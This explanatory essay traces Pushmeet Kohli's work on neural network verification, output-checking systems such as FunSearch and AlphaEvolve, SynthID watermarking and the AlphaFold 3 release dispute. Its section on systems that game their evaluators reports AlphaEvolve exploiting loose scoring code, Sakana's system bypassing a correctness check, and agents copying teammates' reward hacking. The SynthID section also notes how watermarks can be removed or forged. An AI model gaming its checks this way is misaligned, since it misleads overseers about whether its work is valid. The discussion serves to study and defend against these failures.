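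At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, however, IBP had a higher verified error than the method by Wong and colleagues (49.98% against 46.11%). The exact solver also improved on IBP's own estimate by almost six points at this radius, so the network had adapted less completely to the IBP bound.

### Tighter proofs

The simplest way to fix the failed proof in the small example is to split the range of x1 in two. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.6, IBP shows that h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 is at least 0.6, so the bound is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.05. Both bounds are positive and the two halves cover every case, which proves the property.

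This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too weak, and repeats. It can split the range of an input, or split on a ReLU by treating positive and negative inputs to that ReLU as separate cases. Given enough time, splitting on ReLUs settles every case, which makes the method complete. But 50 undecided ReLUs can produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion. Proving even simple properties of networks is NP-complete, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

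Rudy Bunel, Kohli and others showed in 2018 that several existing verifiers, some from formal methods and some from integer programming, were forms of branch and bound. The verifiers differed in how they chose the splits and computed the bounds. Combining the best choices produced a verifier about 100 times faster than the previous best.

Another remedy is a tighter relaxation. A relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one that still gives a valid bound. IBP is a relaxation too, but it doesn't track how each value depends on the inputs, as a linear relaxation does. In the example, both ReLUs receive only positive inputs, so h1 is exactly x1 − x2 and h2 is exactly x1 + x2. Subtracting cancels x1 and gives the true minimum of 0.15 without any splitting. When the input to a ReLU may be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines. For inputs from −1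 to 1, ReLU(z) never rises above (z + 1)/2. The enclosure loosens the bound somewhat, so modern verifiers combine linear relaxations with branch and bound.

The team's dual approach, which won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, reaches tighter bounds by putting a price on inconsistency. Gowal, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) summarised it in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*. In the small example, the verifier could minimise this instead:

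h2 − h1 − 0.05 + λ[h1 − (x1 − x2)] − λ[h2 − (x1 + x2)]

For any values the network can actually produce, both brackets are zero and the multiplier λ has no effect. The verifier still treats h1, h2, x1 and x2 as independent, each within its own interval, but inconsistent combinations now change the total. With λ = 0 the bound is −0.05, the same as IBP's. It rises to 0.05 with λ = 0.5 and 0.15 with λ = 1. With λ = 2 it falls to −0.45, which is still a valid bound but too loose to be useful.

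No choice of λ can produce a false proof, so the team could let a second neural network, trained alongside the classifier, choose it. This was an early example of AI helping to verify AI, which Kohli later hoped for. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, the second network reduced verified error from 72.21% with plain IBP to 70.79%. The team called the difference surprisingly small, and plain IBP soon did better with careful tuning.

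All these results are best for networks trained for verification, and most networks are not. In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri, Kohli and others used a semidefinite relaxation, which also tracks products of pairs of values. It expresses a ReLU with input z and output h as the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and relaxes the last condition jointly across many neurons. Earlier solvers of this kind ran out of memory on all but small networks, but the new solver's memory use grew only in proportion to the number of neurons. For two networks not trained for verification, it raised verified accuracy from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

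### Physics and text

A robustness specification only compares scores by subtraction, so it is linear in the network's outputs. Many useful properties are nonlinear, such as the energy of a pendulum, which depends on the square of its speed. In 2019 Chongli Qin, Kohli and others extended verification to such properties by relaxing the specification as well as the network. For a network that predicts a pendulum's next position and speed, they tried to prove that the predicted state never has more energy than the current one. The method proved such properties for whole sets of inputs, and it exposed real failures in some of the models it could not verify.

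Text poses a different problem because words change in discrete steps and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a sentence has 20 words with five acceptable synonyms each, there are 147,351 versions with at most three substitutions. Po-Sen Huang, Kohli and others (2019) bounded the network's output for all such versions at once. A network represents words as lists of numbers, so each substitution moves the sentence from one point to another, and three substitutions add three such moves together. Every allowed version therefore lies inside a shape whose corners are the points reached by making each of the 100 possible single moves at three times its length. IBP can use these corners to bound the network's output over the whole shape. Training on this bound greatly improved verified accuracy against swapped synonyms and mistyped characters, while ordinary accuracy fell only slightly.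 The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, and a person must still decide which synonyms preserve the meaning.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2018 depends heavily on the radius. The table shows verified accuracy, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Networks | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 50.0% (70.2%) | 32.0% (49.5%) |
| SortNet with generated images, 2023 | – | 41.8% (54.8%) |
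| IBP combined with adversarial training, 2026 | 66.0% (83.5%) | 35.5% (57.2%) |

The 2026 networks come from a benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SortNet, by contrast, is designed to limit how far any output can move when the input changes, so a proof needs only the gap between the top two scores. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) improved SortNet in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, training it partly on millions of artificial images.

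At the larger radius, methods in the IBP family have barely improved. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned the original method and reached 35.35%, while the best published result for its successors in their comparison was 35.44%. They found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the scores. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images, the results were nearly always worse. The best adversarially trained network keeps 74% accuracy under attack at this radius, but no verifier comes close to confirming that figure.

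The verifiers have improved much more. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from 8 teams a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. These totals make verification look easier than it is, because the people who set the problems choose networks and radii that the tools have some chance of handling.

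Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its score was within 3% of the winner's. This is good evidence that AI can help design verification methods, as Kohli hoped.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many. Transformers, the design behind those models, are also harder to bound because they multiply computed values together. A transformer benchmark used image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and its designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. In the text benchmark, the proof covers only a network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies sentences after a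 language model has turned them into numbers.

A sound method can also give false proofs if the program implementing it has a bug. Ladner and colleagues found that NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Some benchmarks now contain hidden violations to catch such errors. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

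In 2019, Kohli hoped for public, partly standardised tools, and these now largely exist for small networks. DeepMind released its IBP training code in 2018, α,β-CROWN is public, and the VNN-COMP competition has common file formats for networks and specifications. Engineers can run α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, as MathWorks shows in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

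### Are small changes the wrong specification?

Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and others argued in 2018 that most research on adversarial examples studied toy games unconnected to any specific security problem. A real attacker rarely has to start from a given photograph and change it invisibly. Someone who wants to get a banned image past a filter can crop it, redraw it or send a different one. If so, a proof about pixel changes of 8/255 protects against an attack few people would make, and obtaining it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy.

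Kohli and colleagues defended the use of small perturbations in their 2019 post, calling them "an excellent testbed". The specification is easy to state, and anyone can compare methods on it. This defence holds only to the extent that the methods also succeed on other specifications.

Verification methods have transferred well to small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks in the MathWorks example, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. Their specifications cover whole ranges of flight conditions rather than tiny changes to one case. In the original study, some checks took days or never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each. Another benchmark uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The verifier must show that no allowed change in demand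 makes the prediction break limits on power flow or voltage by more than a set tolerance. These limits involve sines and cosines, so they are nonlinear specifications of the kind Qin and Kohli had begun to study.

Transfer to cameras has been much weaker. The specification in the MetaRoom benchmark is realistic: a robot's classifier should recognise an object even if the camera moves. But the example movements in Ladner and colleagues' paper are only a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The benchmark turns each movement into a separate range for every pixel, which discards the fact that all the pixels depend on a single number, the camera's position. IBP failed to prove the small example for the same reason, because it treated h1 and h2 as independent even though they shared an input.

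## Checking outputs and deciding on release in Kohli's science work

No verifier can yet prove much about a network as large as a modern language model. In his science work, Kohli has mostly avoided the problem by checking a model's answers instead of the model. A language model proposes a solution, a separate program called an evaluator tests it, and the system keeps only the proposals that pass. The model can be wrong most of the time, because a bad proposal wastes only a little computing time. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli said that "some of those hallucinations were, in fact, brilliant new insights" and that the evaluator picks them out.

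This leaves much less to prove. A robust classifier must answer correctly on every image in an enormous set, whereas a mathematical construction is a single object that a program can often check completely. Checking outputs and Kohli's robustness work both need a precise specification, so his remark that you can verify only what you can specify applies to both. This connection is an inference, since Kohli did not describe output checking in the interview as a continuation of his robustness work, and TIME's 2023 profile did not connect the two either.

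### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Bernardino Romera-Paredes, Kohli and others published FunSearch, their first system of this kind, in *Nature*, in December 2023. A researcher supplies an evaluator and a template, which is a working program with one short function for the language model to improve. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a few earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt from worst to best.
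2. The language model writes a new version that continues the series.
3. The system runs the program with the new function. It discards versions that crash, take too long or give an invalid answer, and the evaluator scores the rest.
4. Each valid version goes into a store with its score and may appear in later prompts.

The store holds several separate populations of programs so one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches. From time to time, the system empties the worse half of the populations and restarts them with good programs from the others. The language model doesn't change during the search.

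The best-known result concerns cap sets. Take points with eight coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 points. Three different points form a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of three. Any two points x and y therefore determine the third:

z = −(x + y), with each coordinate reduced to its remainder after division by 3

A cap set is a collection of points that contains no complete line. In two dimensions, for example, (2, 1) completes the line through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. With four coordinates, this is the same as asking how many cards in the game Set can lie on the table without a valid set among them.

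The FunSearch template adds points one at a time, skipping any that would complete a line. The language model writes only the function that decides the order in which to try them. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. For each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of points, the evaluator computes the third point on their line and checks whether it is in the set. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second, although there are roughly 10^779 ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points. If none of the third points is in the set, the set is certainly a cap set, however unreliable the language model was, but the check does not show that 512 is the maximum.

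FunSearch's output is also a program that people can read. Kohli told Sequoia that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found symmetries in the code that nobody had recognised in the problem before.

### AlphaEvolve and checks of different strength

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop but can edit whole programs instead of one function in a template. A fast version of Google's Gemini model supplies many proposals, and a stronger version supplies fewer, better ones. The system can start with tests that take little compute and run the more demanding tests only on programs that pass. It needs thousands of proposals, while FunSearch might need millions.

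| Problem | AlphaEvolve's result | What the evaluator checked |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, down from 49 | An exact algebraic identity |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 593, up from 592 | Exact distances between centres |
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of computing capacity | Performance in a simulator on past workloads |
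| A core operation in training Gemini | 23% faster | Running time and correct output on test cases |

DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

The matrix result shows that even an exact check needs careful wording. In 1970, Abraham Waksman found a method with only 46 multiplications, but it works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. It therefore can't be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, which is the main reason to want few multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't have this restriction. "Fewest multiplications" is an incomplete specification because an evaluator that only counted them would not have detected this difference.

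In the data centre, Google runs the program that AlphaEvolve produced, without the language model. Kohli explained that a neural network might schedule jobs better, but engineers could not debug it if something broke, so they prefer code they can read. However, simulating past workloads measures the program's average performance and cannot guarantee that it will handle an unusual day well. The scheduling check is closer to the ordinary testing that Kohli warned about in 2019 than to the cap set check, which covers every case that matters.

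### AlphaProof

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, is the strictest evaluator. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved.

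To train AlphaProof, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because the system could still learn from a valid proof of a slightly different statement. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

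By November 2026, this kind of check had been applied to the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof found with the company's Claude model, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### When the evaluator is weak

Kohli told Sequoia that AlphaEvolve suits any problem with an evaluator people can trust. If the evaluator is an imperfect computer model of reality, he said, someone must also test the result in the real world. He said the two main bottlenecks for AI in science are this validation and making the tools accessible.

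DeepMind's GNoME project shows what can go wrong. In November 2023, DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it considered stable enough to be promising. Neural networks proposed the crystals, and researchers estimated their energy using density functional theory, a standard approximation from quantum physics. A crystal counted as stable if it did not tend to break down into competing compounds with lower total energy.

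In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known materials. Some contained rare radioactive elements, which makes practical use very unlikely. In the calculations, each kind of atom also has a fixed place, but in many real crystals different atoms share places at random, so an ordered crystal listed as new might be a known disordered one. Cheetham and Seshadri preferred to call the entries proposed compounds rather than materials.

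DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper). This is good evidence that the method often picks out crystals that can exist, but it doesn't address the criticism about usefulness, which the evaluator never measured. Although GNoME passed its check, DeepMind claimed more in the announcement than that check could support.

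A system can also report how far to trust each answer. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for every part of a predicted protein, and Kohli thinks this is a large part of why biologists use it. He said that even if 99% of its predictions were right, an unlucky researcher could spend a year or two on a wrong one and then give up on the tool. He also said that current language models lack this calibrated uncertainty. But a confidence score is much weaker than a proof, since it can be wrong on proteins unlike those in the training data.

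DeepMind's AI co-scientist, which generates research hypotheses, relies on an even weaker check, in which copies of Gemini criticise and rank other copies' ideas. Kohli suggested that this may work because Gemini judges ideas better than it produces them. But the copies are all the same model, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### Systems that game their evaluators

An evaluator can also fail because a search exploits a flaw in its code. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Tao reported that it was extremely good at finding exploits in their scoring code. For example, if the code allowed small numerical errors, AlphaEvolve might place many points in almost the same spot and get a high score for a meaningless answer. The researchers had to write stricter evaluators, such as ones that used exact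 arithmetic.

The Japanese company Sakana AI missed such an exploit. In February 2025 it announced that an evolutionary system had made some programs for graphics processors 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that one of the programs was slower than the original, and Sakana admitted that its system had bypassed the correctness check.

An evolutionary loop makes such flaws especially dangerous because it tries thousands of proposals, keeps whatever scores well, and shows the winners to the language model as examples to improve on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that examples can strongly influence agents. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this.

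An evaluator inside a powerful search therefore has the same problem as the defences that Kohli's team broke in 2018. It has to work even on the most misleading proposal the search can find, and its accuracy on typical proposals is a poor guide to whether it will. Lean comes close to this standard because its core is small and many people have examined it, but a researcher's new scoring script usually does not.

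### SynthID and the marking of AI text

For most AI-generated text, no evaluator can determine whether it is true or harmful, but a developer can at least make it identifiable. SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri, Kohli and others described in *Nature* in October 2024, does this by adding a statistical watermark. The project is linked to Kohli's earlier work by its researchers, since Dathathri, Po-Sen Huang, Rudy Bunel and Sven Gowal had all worked with him on robustness or verification.

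A language model writes by drawing each word, or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. SynthID uses a secret key and the few preceding words to give every candidate a score that looks random. In the simplest version, each score is 0 or 1. The system draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and outputs the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The full version runs a knockout tournament with many rounds and new scores in each. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores for a text and check whether they are higher than expected by chance.

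Suppose the model considers two words equally likely. Half the time the two words have the same score and the watermark has no effect. Otherwise, the word that scores 1 wins unless both draws produced the other word, so it wins three times in four. The chance that the output scores 1 is therefore:

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8

Unmarked text would score 1 half the time, so over 200 such choices it averages 100 ones. Marked text averages 125, a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations. Because the scores are random, neither word is favored on average over all possible keys.

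But if the model assigns one word a 99% probability, the chance of a 1 rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. A detector would then need more than 100,000 words for the same confidence. Watermarks therefore work poorly on factual answers, where few continuations are acceptable.

The *Nature* paper included a live trial on about 20 million Gemini responses. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.02% or less between watermarked and unwatermarked text, and the differences were not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that users didn't notice a loss of quality. It did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

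Thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens the mark, and anyone running an open model can switch it off. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a human wrote the text. Attackers can also forge watermarks. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn to forge or remove some related watermarks by spending less than $50 on queries.

When DeepMind made the text version of SynthID freely available in 2024, Kohli told *MIT Technology Review* that it would help other developers detect text from their own models and so build AI responsibly. This modest claim fits what the method can do, which is identify the output of developers who cooperate. He has continued this work, and his Google Research author page lists an article about expanding Google's tools for showing how people created and edited content.

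### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, whereas AlphaFold 2 mainly handled proteins. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, but the AlphaFold 3 paper came with only pseudocode, a non-runnable outline of the program. Researchers could use the model for non-commercial work through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day.

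Structural biologists protested within days. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that nobody could test the paper's claims properly. The website did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for them were among the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, more than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of May.

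*Nature* and DeepMind gave different reasons for the missing code. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers several factors in such decisions, including biosecurity. Kohli said DeepMind had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

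Biosecurity is unlikely to have been the main reason, given DeepMind's own safety case. On the day of publication, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), including Kohli, concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the model was safe to release. They had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. They argued that AlphaFold predicts structures and does not design new proteins, and that it did not materially increase risk compared with other leading prediction tools already available. They blocked a small number of viral sequences on the website, but described this as a trial of screening for more powerful models in future.

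The comparison with existing tools is reasonable for a single release, but as a general rule it can let total risk rise a long way without any one release failing the test, because each new model only has to be about as risky as the last. Griffin and colleagues partly recognised this problem, since they planned to study the risk from several biological tools used together.

After the letter had gathered more than 500 signatures, Kohli and Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release of the code and weights to 11 November 2024, so they kept the promise. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but it is of little use without the weights, which went only to academics who asked for them, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Website screening cannot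 control how someone uses a downloaded copy, so after the release any protection depended on who received the weights.

The restrictions also gave others a reason to rebuild the model. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University started doing this from the pseudocode, GEN reports. By October 2025, five companies wanted to jointly train the resulting model, OpenFold3, on their private data, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

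### Release terms since AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's most open release remains the AlphaFold Database, which anyone can use, including companies. It holds about 200 million predicted protein structures, compared with roughly 200,000 that laboratories had determined by experiment. DeepMind has set more restrictive terms for AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

| Release | Non-commercial researchers | Companies |
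|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold Database, from 2021 | Free download | Free download |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Code; weights for academics on request | No access to code or weights for commercial use |
| AlphaGenome, June 2025 | Online access; model itself from January 2026 | No online access at first |
| AlphaGenome Atlas, September 2026 | Free for academics | Access planned through Google Cloud |
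| AlphaGenome 2, November 2026 | Free online access | Private preview |

More than 3,000 scientists were using AlphaGenome online before DeepMind open-sourced the model (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model*, 2026). The Atlas contains ready-made predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes in human DNA (Constantin, *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*, 2026). Researchers can get much of a model's value from published predictions like these without having access to the model.

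Kohli co-authored *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), which announced AlphaGenome's successor on 11 November 2026. PyTorchKR's *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026) reports that DeepMind will release the code and weights after the paper is formally published. Until then, researchers depend on DeepMind's servers and are not allowed to train other models on the outputs, according to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*. If DeepMind releases the code together with the paper, it will meet the main demand of the 2024 protest, though reviewers would still need access before publication.
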